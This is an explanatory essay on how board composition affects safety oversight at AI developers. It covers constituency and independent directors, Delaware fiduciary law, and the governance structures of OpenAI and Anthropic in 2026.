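# Board composition and the quality of safety oversight at AI developers

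## What a board does, and what safety oversight asks of it

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a company. Its members choose the chief executive, approve the company's plans and are legally responsible for how they supervise the managers who carry out those plans. At companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the board's authority includes deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release. People have publicly debated who should sit on these boards since November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

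Investors, business partners and other interested groups put some directors on the board. Some argue that these directors defend whoever chose them, and that a board full of them cannot settle questions of strategy or safety. Others argue that they are the best placed to challenge management, because they know more and have more at stake.

### Directors, managers and shareholders

Shareholders elect the directors in most companies, but they do not run the business. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and under Delaware's *General Corporation Law* a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The phrase "under the direction of" lets managers do the daily work while the directors, most of whom have other jobs, supervise.

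A board keeps only a few major decisions for itself. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to the law, lists long-term plans and strategies among them, as well as hiring and firing executives. The OECD, whose corporate governance principles many governments use as a model, adds that the board should specify what kinds of risk the company will accept, and how much.

A board decides by a majority vote of the directors present at a valid meeting, unless the company's own rules require more. It can delegate most of its powers to a committee of as few as one director. In some countries, companies have an executive board and, above it, a supervisory board on which employees often have seats.

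*Strategic Director Appointments* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes two roles for a board, monitoring and advising. Directors monitor because they cannot be sure of the manager's motives. They advise because a project may turn out badly even under an honest manager, and some of them have seen similar projects before. An AI developer's board needs to do both, because a chief executive may be too eager for a release or may misread the test results.

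### Kinds of seat

- An executive director also works as a manager of the company, most often as its chief executive.
- A founder may hold a seat through a job, through shares with extra votes, or through an agreement that outlasts both.
- An investor director comes from a venture fund or large shareholder, which often bargains for the seat when it puts in its money. Lenders sometimes do the same.
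- A partner director comes from a firm that trades with the company. For an AI developer the obvious case is a supplier of computing power.
- An employee director speaks for the workforce.
- A public director owes the seat to a government or public body.
- An independent director has no job at the company and no material tie to it.
- A board observer may attend meetings and read the papers but has no vote. A contract usually creates the position.

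Sepe (2013), in *Intruders in the Boardroom*, uses the term "constituency director" for someone whom one group places on the board, and "sponsor" for that group. Constituency directors include investor, partner, employee and public directors. The British term is "nominee director".

The line between them and the independent directors is less clear than the labels suggest. *Questioning an Independent Director's Independence*, in Today's General Counsel, reported an argument by the scholars Elias, Kamar and Kastiel about "repeaters", directors whom private-equity firms and law firms nominate repeatedly. Such a director may have no tie to the company but still need to avoid upsetting the sponsor who could offer the next seat. A director can therefore be independent of the company without being independent of a sponsor.

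### Whom directors must serve

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. Directors owe the company two such duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests above their own and a sponsor's.

Under Delaware law, a director who acts for the investors behind the appointment, rather than for the company and all its shareholders, breaches the duty of loyalty. A Delaware court restated this rule in April 2026 in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco*, a dispute over a financing plan that one class of shareholders opposed. Jenkins (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties*, quotes Vice Chancellor Laster's opinion: "Delaware law does not generally recognize constituency directors."

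Yet the same state's statute lets a company give one class of shareholders the right to elect its own director, and only that class can then vote the director out without cause. Gelter and Helleringer (2015), in *Lift Not the Painted Veil! To Whom Are Directors' Duties Really Owed?*, find this tension across the United States and several European countries, and come close to calling it hypocrisy. A legislature may require employee seats, for example, and then forbid the people in them to press the employees' case. They argue that the contradiction survives because the duty is so vague. Courts mostly tell directors what they must not do, and leave them to work out the company's interest among themselves.

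Courts also give directors a lot of room and can let even a foolish decision stand. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that a board made carefully and in good faith, provided that most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it. The standard for carelessness is gross negligence.

Directors have even more discretion in a public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form of both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) described the first ruling on how this duty applies when control of a PBC changes hands. The board of MPower Financing, which lends to international students, had approved a deal that raised two lenders' combined stake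 from 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the best price. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no duty to maximise shareholder value in such a deal. The statute protects them if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning seems to carry over. A PBC board could hold back a profitable model on safety grounds, or give safety rather little weight, with little legal risk either way. People outside the company cannot object in court, because only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the public purpose (jeanne-s 2026, a personal post on the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic). The word "disinterested" also matters, since a director whose sponsor stands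 to gain from a decision may not qualify.

A nonprofit, which has a mission and no shareholders, may also control a company and so be able to choose its directors. For example, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's operating company. According to jeanne-s, those directors must put the mission ahead of profit in safety and security decisions, a condition that the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated.

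Board composition matters because the law leaves directors so much latitude in what they decide.

### The claim that representatives bargain

The OECD says a board should not act "as an assembly of individual representatives from various constituencies". The Good Governance Institute, in *Nominee directors*, describes boards that split into factions, with each nominee arguing for a narrow interest. Both passages offer advice rather than measurements, but the argument behind them is serious.

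The law firm Honigman observes that letting a class of shareholders elect its own director would serve little purpose if that director did not advocate its views. The selection process also makes directors chosen by a particular group more partisan. In an account of worker-directors published by Knowledge at Wharton, employees see the seat as a labour advocate's post, and so become more likely to elect activists. Directors who disappoint the group that sponsored them can lose their seats.

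Suppose a board with several such directors considers delaying a new model by three months for more tests. The computing supplier would lose sales, an investor would face a lower valuation in the next funding round, and the employees' director has colleagues who hoped to sell shares in that round. Each director has a respectable reason to object. The delay would mostly benefit strangers who might otherwise be harmed, and none of them has a seat on the board. If the board acts only when nobody objects, the delay fails, as does any other plan that hurts a sponsor's interests. The board can pass only what every sponsor can accept, which rarely includes a serious change of strategy or a serious safety measure.

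The argument assumes that directors follow their sponsors on important decisions and that a single objection is enough to stop a proposal. Either assumption could be false. On most boards the second is a matter of habit, since the default rule is a majority vote. A board that votes can overrule the computing supplier. It may still produce a bad result if a majority of sponsors want the same wrong thing, but the problem would then be domination rather than deadlock and would need a different remedy.

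### The claim that representatives know more and care more

Defenders of constituency directors start with the poor record of independent directors. Hill and Nili point out in *Independence Reconceived* that independent directors have brought no visible financial benefit and that corporate scandals have regularly occurred while they served on boards.

*Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019) describes independent directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". The board typically meets every two months. Management largely shapes the agenda and selects the papers, and directors cannot easily investigate further. Their main source of information from outside management is the share price. The paper's example is JPMorgan Chase, a bank whose revenue grew from $1.8 billion to $99.6 billion between 1976 and 2017, and whose staff grew from 9,662 to 252,539. Over the same period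 its board shrank from 24 directors to about a dozen, and by the end all of them except the chief executive were independent. That board did not prevent the "London Whale" affair, in which the bank lost $6.2 billion on trades whose stated purpose was to reduce risk.

Their proposal borrows from private equity, where an investment firm buys a company and fills its board with people who have staff to support them and a large financial stake in the result. Sepe defends sponsors' seats on different grounds. He argues that some investors cannot fully protect themselves by contract and would not invest without a seat, so the company would lose their capital.

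Neither argument settles the question for safety. Sepe shows why a sponsor would want a seat, but not that the board then makes better decisions. Gilson and Gordon describe their essay as a sketch, and say only that the private-equity model "seems associated" with high value creation. A private-equity firm also usually controls the company outright, so its directors have roughly the same aims, whereas the bargaining claim is about boards whose members have several sponsors with conflicting aims. And a director with a large financial stake in the company has a strong motive to learn about dangers that would reduce its value, but a weaker one when the losses fall on other people.

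### Why safety is harder to oversee than sales

A board oversees safety by learning about dangers from the company's AI systems, questioning management about them and, where needed, changing or stopping management's plans. Safety oversight differs from ordinary business oversight in ways that are relevant to both claims.

The worst harms are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence of good oversight. Suppose that each release carried a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. A board that approved twenty releases without asking any questions would still have about an 82% chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.99 to the power of 20). Directors can use quarterly figures to correct mistakes in overseeing sales, but they may get no feedback on catastrophic risk until it is too late to use it. Assessing decision quality, meaning how often a board chooses rightly given what its members could have known, therefore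 requires looking at how the board reached its decisions as well as what happened next.

The losses also fall on outsiders. Quartz reported that the Californian utility PG&E faced potential liabilities of $30 billion from wildfires, including one that the company conceded its equipment had probably started. PG&E held $2 billion of insurance and filed for bankruptcy protection. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so past a certain point its owners lose nothing more from further damage. PG&E already had six felony convictions for safety violations connected with a 2010 pipeline explosion, but the plan to bring in a board with many safety specialists came after the fires.

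The people who build a model usually run many of the tests on it, understand the results best and write the summary that reaches the board. Under Delaware law, directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers are fully protected, but they are also expected to read those reports critically, which is hard when a report is too technical for them to follow.

### Five criteria for judging safety oversight

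1. Competence. Enough directors must understand the evidence to notice when a reassuring summary does not follow from the tests behind it. General business experience does not supply this, and neither does a seat won by investment.

2. Information that does not come only through management. The OECD recommends that internal auditors report to an independent committee of the board, and that staff have a confidential way to raise concerns. Outside testing is another route. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that leading AI developers should commission third-party audits of their models. An audit helps the board only if the findings reach it before management has edited them.

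3. Time. When Delaware courts assess whether directors took care, they ask how long the directors had to review the material. A committee that receives several hundred pages of test results the evening before a launch has the information in only a formal sense.

4. Power to stop. John Uhrig, who reviewed Australia's public bodies for its government, concluded that a board works well only with full power to act, including the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Parliament of Australia's *The Uhrig Report and the proposed changes to EFIC* (2004) records his advice for cases where ministers would not hand over that power: do without a board. For an AI developer the equivalent is authority over the release decision, the choice whether a new model may be deployed.

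5. A record of having changed decisions. Wachtell Lipton advises PBC boards to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests, which is sensible protection against a lawsuit and weak evidence of oversight. Better evidence would be a release that the board delayed, a test that it added or a plan that management withdrew after questioning. A board that has never stopped anything might have had managers who brought it only sound proposals, so the absence of vetoes does not convict it. But if the directors cannot name one decision that came out differently because of them, there is little reason to credit them with the company's safety.

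## Who appoints the directors of the leading AI developers

In late 2026, a nonprofit's directors choose OpenAI's board, and a trust and seven founders choose Anthropic's. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's operating company when it restructured in October 2025, and Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, but none of the three has a right to choose a director. The argument that constituency directors bargain for their sponsors would therefore matter less at these two companies than at one where investors and business partners had filled the board.

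### The boards in late 2026

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, as of June 2026. In July the Foundation added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. In September it added Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped found AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. If nobody has left since June, the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also make up the board of the operating company, OpenAI Group. Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it issued before listing on Nasdaq in November.

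| Board | Seats | Who chooses the directors | Founders and executives | Chosen by outside investors or partners | Other directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 11 | Its own directors | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| OpenAI Group | 9 | The OpenAI Foundation's board | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 7 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (4); shareholders, with the founders holding most of the votes (3) | 2 | 0 | 4, and one whom Anthropic had yet to name in September |

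The last column is not a strict count of independent directors. Vélez and Vince, for instance, run companies that buy from OpenAI. Even if both counted as partners, they would hold two of OpenAI's nine board seats.

Founders have the deciding vote in board elections at the large listed developers. Shareholders elect the boards of Alphabet and Meta every year, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, hold most of the votes because they own shares with ten votes each. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and its listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Some directors at these companies come from investors or suppliers, but none of them could keep a seat for long against the founders' wishes. John Doerr and Ram Shriram, who invested in Google in its first years,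 were still on Alphabet's board in 2025, and Hock Tan, who runs the chip company Broadcom, joined Meta's in 2024.

The French developer Mistral is still private. Its partner ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, bought about 11% of the company in September 2025 and took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which advises on strategy and technology.

### How Anthropic divides the power to choose directors

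Anthropic has five classes of common share, according to Financial Express's report on the revised prospectus. Most exist to separate owning the company from choosing its directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the company's single Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove four of its seven directors. The share has no economic value and generally carries no vote on other shareholder matters. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic intends there to be five of them, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

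The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit pointed out. It has to act through its four directors, whose votes would be enough at a full meeting of a seven-person board. If they refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. This makes the trust's power slow and rather blunt, better suited to a disagreement about the company's direction than to a dispute over a model due for release next week.

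Anthropic's seven co-founders control the single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders decide how to use it by majority, with one vote each, so any four of them can fill three of the seven board seats regardless of how other shareholders vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, hold two of those three seats.

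Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry the remaining 49.9%. The prospectus attributes about 1.7 billion of these shares to the seven founders, including options and shares that Dario Amodei votes for others. At the offer price of $83 a share, those would be worth about $141 billion, or roughly $20 billion per founder. So although the Class F share has no economic value, the people who vote it stand to gain a great deal of money if the company succeeds. They have pledged 80% of their personal holdings to charity, which weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, since a donor may also want the gift to be large.

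Class N shares are mainly for strategic partners. They have no votes except where the law requires one, and they generally convert to Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A partner can therefore own a large part of Anthropic's value and have almost no say in who runs it. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few limited matters and no claim on profits. Neither the partners nor these employees have a seat on the board.

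These arrangements make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, because one holder, the trust, can elect most of the board. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its requirements. Anthropic says that most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and pay committees. But it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee, as KSL reported. Nasdaq normally bars executives from that committee so that they do not help select the people who will supervise them.

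The founders' control will end, though not soon. A founder loses a place in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" for removal. Once only two founders or their successors remain, a transition begins in which the Class F share loses its extra votes. The board will then divide into three groups, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Even an outsider who won every available seat would need two annual elections to gain a majority. Companies once adopted this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American ones have since dropped it because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders.

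Anthropic's prospectus warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that no later issue of shares will dilute their votes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The offering still raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. This poses a problem for Sepe's defence of sponsors' board seats, that some investors would not invest without one. His argument concerns private companies, whose investors cannot easily sell. But Anthropic's largest partners committed tens of billions without a vote, so it seems that a company in enough demand can raise capital without giving up seats.

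### The investor who did have a seat

Anthropic once had an ordinary investor director. The venture firm Spark Capital led a funding round in the spring of 2023, and one of its partners, Yasmin Razavi, joined the board.

The board structure in Anthropic's prospectus gives Spark no seat to fill. The trust appoints four directors, and holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, two of whom are the Amodeis. Anthropic had not named the third in the copy of the filing that Reuters saw in September. Someone from Spark could still take that seat, but they would need the founders' votes and so would depend on the founders, rather than Spark, for the seat.

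The change removes one source of bargaining on the board. It also removes a director with money at stake and no job at the company, the kind Gilson and Gordon want more of. Whether losing that director harms safety depends on which of the two claims about constituency directors is closer to the truth. Anthropic is in effect relying on the first claim being right, at least for investors.

### Is the trust independent of the company it watches?

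Critics of the trust have mostly accepted its purpose but doubted its strength. One complaint is that the trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. Management can influence the choice without a formal veto, since trustees who want a good working relationship will tend to avoid candidates whom the company dislikes. In the trust's defence, trustees have no shares to protect, and the obvious alternatives for choosing them are worse for this purpose. Shareholders would probably pick people who favour returns, and a government might pick people who favour its own interests.

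However, the trustees may have their own careers to consider. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reported the move in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, which describes the trustees as independent of management and investors. The move shows the remaining trustees that a senior job at Anthropic is a possible next step, though it doesn't show that Cuéllar went easy on the company as a trustee. Private equity's "repeaters" have the same problem. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for some years after they leave would address most of the problem at the trust.

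His departure also left the trust with two of its five places vacant until Stubbs joined in October. In the meantime, three trustees held the power to elect most of the board while the company prepared the largest share offering in history. Stubbs's appointment left one place open. The other three trustees at that point were the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. All four have plenty of experience running and advising large institutions, but none made a career in AI safety research, one of the fields the trust is supposed to cover.

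Others complained that the trust was slow to use its power. Under Anthropic's original plan, the trust would fill a growing number of board seats until it had chosen a majority. It chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. Critics took this as a sign that the trustees were passive or that the company was in no hurry. The complaint has less force now that the trust has a settled right to fill four of the seven seats, but it was fair at the time, because Anthropic was making consequential decisions about its models when the trust had chosen few of its directors.

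The most serious criticism of the trust is that it might not survive a conflict with shareholders. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. The defence is reasonable in principle, since a self-selecting body that nobody can correct is also dangerous. But shareholders would be most likely to use the failsafe when the trust had just cost them money, which is the situation the trust exists for.

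If the founders' new Class F share counts in a supermajority vote to weaken the trust, the vote could not pass without it, so outside investors would need most of the founders to agree. The trust's safety would then depend on the founders, some of whom are executives whom the trust's directors supervise. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, though the MPower ruling showed that the law leaves directors a great deal of freedom in how they do that.

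### OpenAI's board appoints itself, more or less

Since October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, and the Foundation's board can remove them at any time. OpenAI accepted these terms, among many others, so that the attorneys general of Delaware and California would not oppose its restructuring. The Delaware conditions appear in Delaware News (2025), and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains a fuller list.

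The Foundation's power comes from its Class N shares. (Anthropic's Class N shares, which its partners hold, have almost no votes.) OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells its main assets or, in most cases, issues new shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any loss of its sole right to appoint directors.

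The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, formally chooses every director of the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit remains in control, and he presented the new structure as a simpler version of the old one. But the two boards are mostly the same people. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they cast nine of the eleven votes when the Foundation considers whether to remove a company director. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors.

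Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said at the time that the two boards were nearly identical and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of OpenAI's critics that includes a former employee, argued that if the directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors does almost nothing to protect the mission. The power would mainly strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover by Musk.

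A power that keeps investors from choosing directors protects whoever is already on the board, whether or not they care about safety.

OpenAI replies that separate boards would work against each other, and that the overlap keeps its mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because a Foundation board that never saw the company's plans would have trouble judging them, and the company's earlier history gives little reason to think that a board at odds with management works well. But OpenAI is assuming that its mission and commercial success usually align. The attorneys general evidently expected them to conflict sometimes, because they required directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

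They also required some separation between the two boards. The chair of the Foundation's safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, and within a year of the restructuring at least one other Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had still not named that person after ten months. Christiano was appointed soon afterwards. The OpenAI Foundation announced him as a member of its own board only, whereas it had announced Vélez and Vince as members of both, so he appears to be the second separate director. OpenAI had earlier said that an existing director would fill this role. A newcomer with technical knowledge and no history on the company's board is arguably the better choice, but two separate directors out of eleven can only inform the others and object, and cannot decide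 anything on their own.

The remaining nine directors have to keep track of which board they are acting for. To address this, the attorneys general required annual training on the duties of each role, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training can help a director who is confused about whom to serve, but it does little to stop one who understands the conflict from favoring the company anyway.

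The critics also question how OpenAI decides who is independent. Most of the company's directors must be independent, which the California agreement defines as having no job in the company and no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board decides who meets that test. Vélez's and Vince's companies are large enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website. A bank that buys software from OpenAI has less at stake than a supplier that has built data centres for it, and a customer may want a more cautious developer. The larger worry is that directors judge their own colleagues by a vague standard, with no outside check unless an attorney general acts.

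The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI Group's growth. At the restructuring it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that will give it many more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that these holdings give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. This incentive is harder to notice because the money would go to charitable work, and a director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation does more good. Anthropic's trust avoids this particular problem because the Class T share would be worth nothing however high the company's share price rose.

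OpenAI's outside shareholders have one power over directors. By a two-thirds vote, they can remove up to a third of the company's board, or three of its nine directors, in any twelve months. This would be very hard to do against the Foundation's wishes. Based on the stakes at the restructuring, the Foundation holds 26%, so about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for removal. Employees and other investors, with 47%, would need Microsoft's support. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Removal would become easier if new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake, and OpenAI is considering a stock-market listing as soon as 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's rights would survive a listing.

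### Influence without a seat

The bargaining claim may still apply to these companies even if investors and partners have no board seats. A seat is only one way to influence a board, and it may not be the best one for a very large partner.

After Altman's return in November 2023, Microsoft took a nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in several countries were examining the partnership. American antitrust law also restricts people from serving as directors of two competing companies, which gives large technology firms another reason to be wary of board seats at AI developers.

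An observer can learn what the board is thinking and argue with it before it decides. Observers do not normally owe the company a fiduciary duty, so they can serve their sponsor more openly than a director may. Microsoft's observer watched the company on behalf of an investor, but an observer can also serve a mission, as Kolter does. The California agreement gives him, as chair of the Foundation's safety committee, the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and to receive the information its directors regularly get.

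Contracts can give a partner more influence than a board observer has. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares, claims on revenue, consultation rights, some control rights and exclusivity on certain matters. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff worried that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. They were concerned mainly with competition and did not test whether the rights had changed any decision about safety. But a right to be consulted before a major decision gives a partner much of the influence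 a board seat would, without any duty to the company.

Anthropic's spending commitments may matter more than any formal right. By the time it listed, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was just under $17 billion. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering and can expect to grow, so it is in no immediate danger of running out of money. Yet every director who considers holding back a model, including those the trust chose, has to think about how to pay for the computing power.

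Some of the same firms are suppliers, shareholders and rivals at once. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Alphabet competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, and Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI. If such a firm had a director on Anthropic's board, the other directors would at least know whose interests the director might be defending. They could ask the director to leave the room, and a court could examine the vote. If the firm applies pressure through a supply contract instead, the board is likely to hear about it from the chief executive, and independent directors may see it only as a cost.

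## How a director comes to serve the party that appointed them

A sponsor can often count on its director without giving any orders. Gelter and Helleringer write that a director's loyalty begins when the sponsor chooses them, and that the sponsor's power not to reappoint them strengthens it. They add that directors who sincerely try to serve the whole company may favour their sponsor without noticing.

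Pay can strengthen a director's loyalty to the party that appointed them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that an investment firm may tie a director's pay to its earnings from the company, and that the director may owe separate duties to the investment firm and its investors. A venture fund partner who voted to hold back a profitable model might have to justify the vote to colleagues whose income depended on the release.

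A sponsor's plans also affect which questions its director thinks to ask. Venture funds make their money when they sell their shares, so their directors tend to judge a plan partly by how it affects the chances of a sale or a stock-market listing. *The Constituency Director* (Hinsey, 2008) describes private-equity and venture directors who stay on the board after a listing until their firm has sold all its shares. A danger that would take five years to appear matters less to a fund that expects to sell its shares within two years.

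Gratitude is a weaker explanation for a director's loyalty to their sponsor than it seems. Gelter and Helleringer cite Randall Morck's work on reciprocity, the wish to return a favour, but Morck was explaining why directors defer to the insiders who invited them onto the board. He also suggested that directors who work closely together come to see the board as their team and reject outside threats to its members. Both tendencies would make a constituency director more loyal to the chief executive and the other directors, and perhaps less loyal to the sponsor.

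A director may also respond to shareholders' fears more than to their interests. Gelter and Helleringer describe an argument by Amitai Aviram that directors can easily win credit by acting on risks that shareholders overestimate. An AI developer's board could therefore spend its time on the dangers investors have read about most recently and give little attention to less familiar ones.

### How strong is the pull?

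There is little direct evidence. Gelter and Helleringer admit that most research on boards is about whether directors are independent, not whether they represent an outside group. It is also hard to separate the effect of a lender's board seat from the effect of the loan, since a large lender has influence even without a seat.

The most direct study cited is by Adams, Licht and Sagiv, who gave directors hypothetical dilemmas. Swedish employee directors were more likely to side with employees when employees' and shareholders' interests conflicted. This supports the claim that constituency directors lean towards their own group, though people may answer a questionnaire differently from how they vote in a boardroom. Employee directors were also employees before they joined the board, so the result may reflect who gets the seat more than any later pressure from the party that appointed them.

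Employee seats on German boards seem to affect companies, but the data don't show whether the effect is good. Employees hold half the supervisory board seats at Germany's largest companies. Gorton and Schmid found that such companies traded at a 31% discount to those where employees held only a third of the seats. FitzRoy and Kraft, however, found that the arrangement slightly raised productivity after its introduction in 1976. The discount could mean that these boards make bad decisions, or only that workers keep more of what the company earns.

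It is reasonable to expect constituency directors to favor the parties that appointed them, but nobody has measured how strongly they do so when the stakes are high.

### One duty for directors with different loyalties

Courts respond to this tendency by holding every director to the same duty. In its April 2026 *Guilbeau* ruling, the Delaware court reasoned that a director who could favour one group would have two masters, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Duties of Blockholder Directors* (2026).

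Similarly, German lawyers generally hold that a sponsor may not bind its director to follow instructions, and most apply this even when the sponsor is a government. But they tend to accept that a large shareholder's interests partly define what is good for the company, which allows the shareholder much of the influence that the ban on instructions would otherwise prevent.

A takeover offer shows why a single duty is hard to follow. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid first in a sale. Suppose they receive the first $50 million of any sale, and the common shareholders, mostly founders and employees, receive the rest. A buyer offers $50 million. If the board refuses, the company has a one in four chance of becoming worth $200 million, and otherwise it will be worth $10 million.

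| Who gets what | Accept the offer | Refuse it (average result) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred shareholders | $50 million | $20 million |
| Common shareholders | $0 | $37.5 million |
| Whole company | $50 million | $57.5 million |

Refusing the sale is better for the company by $7.5 million on average, but it costs the preferred shareholders $30 million. Investors can usually exchange preferred shares for common ones, which gives them a part of any big success. Even if they could take 40% of the $200 million that way, refusing would leave them with an average of only $27.5 million, so they would still want to sell. On these figures, a director employed by a venture fund who votes for the sale is doing their job for the fund but serving the company poorly.

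The directors of Trados faced this kind of conflict. Selling the company benefited the preferred shareholders and left the common shareholders with nothing, and some directors worked for or partly owned funds that held preferred shares. Gelter and Helleringer recount that in 2009 the Delaware court refused those directors the protection of the business judgment rule.

Without that protection, the directors had to prove the sale was fair. They succeeded in 2013 because the court found that the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale. Common shareholders who object to a deal like this therefore need to show a conflict of interest, and their shares must also have had some value before the sale.

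### Who counts as conflicted

*Guilbeau* shows how a court decides which directors have divided loyalties. Footprint, a McDonald's supplier, was short of cash in early 2023 after a merger failed. Three investment funds that already held its preferred shares offered to invest up to $500 million more. Their terms valued the company at $500 million, half the valuation used for emergency loans a few months earlier. The board did not pursue two other approaches, one that valued the company at $670 million and an unwritten one that valued it at $1 billion.

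The funds took $450 million of Footprint's new shares. Other shareholders had three weeks to decide whether to buy the remaining $50 million, and could inspect the company's records only after committing. If Footprint later sold for $1.2 billion, the investors who had bought new shares would get all their money back. Those with the same class of shares who had not bought in would recover 4%, according to Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc* (2026).

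Some early investors sued. In a second opinion in the case, the court considered whether enough of the ten directors were free of conflicts when they approved the deal. It treated four as "dual fiduciaries", people who owed loyalty both to Footprint and to an investor with something special to gain. It also counted the chief technology officer as conflicted, because he might have risked his job by opposing a conflicted majority. With five of the ten conflicted, the court applied its strictest test, called entire fairness. Under this test, the directors must show that both the price and the process were fair, and honestly believing in the deal is not a defense. The ruling let the case continue and did not find anyone liable.

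A Delaware court did not count the director Richard Daly as conflicted, although an investor had nominated him. The court explained that nomination by a powerful shareholder is the usual way to become a director and isn't enough to disqualify anyone. The plaintiffs needed to show another tie, such as a job with the investor.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, since someone has to nominate every director. However, it misses directors who don't work for the sponsor but hope for another nomination, like the "repeaters" in private equity.

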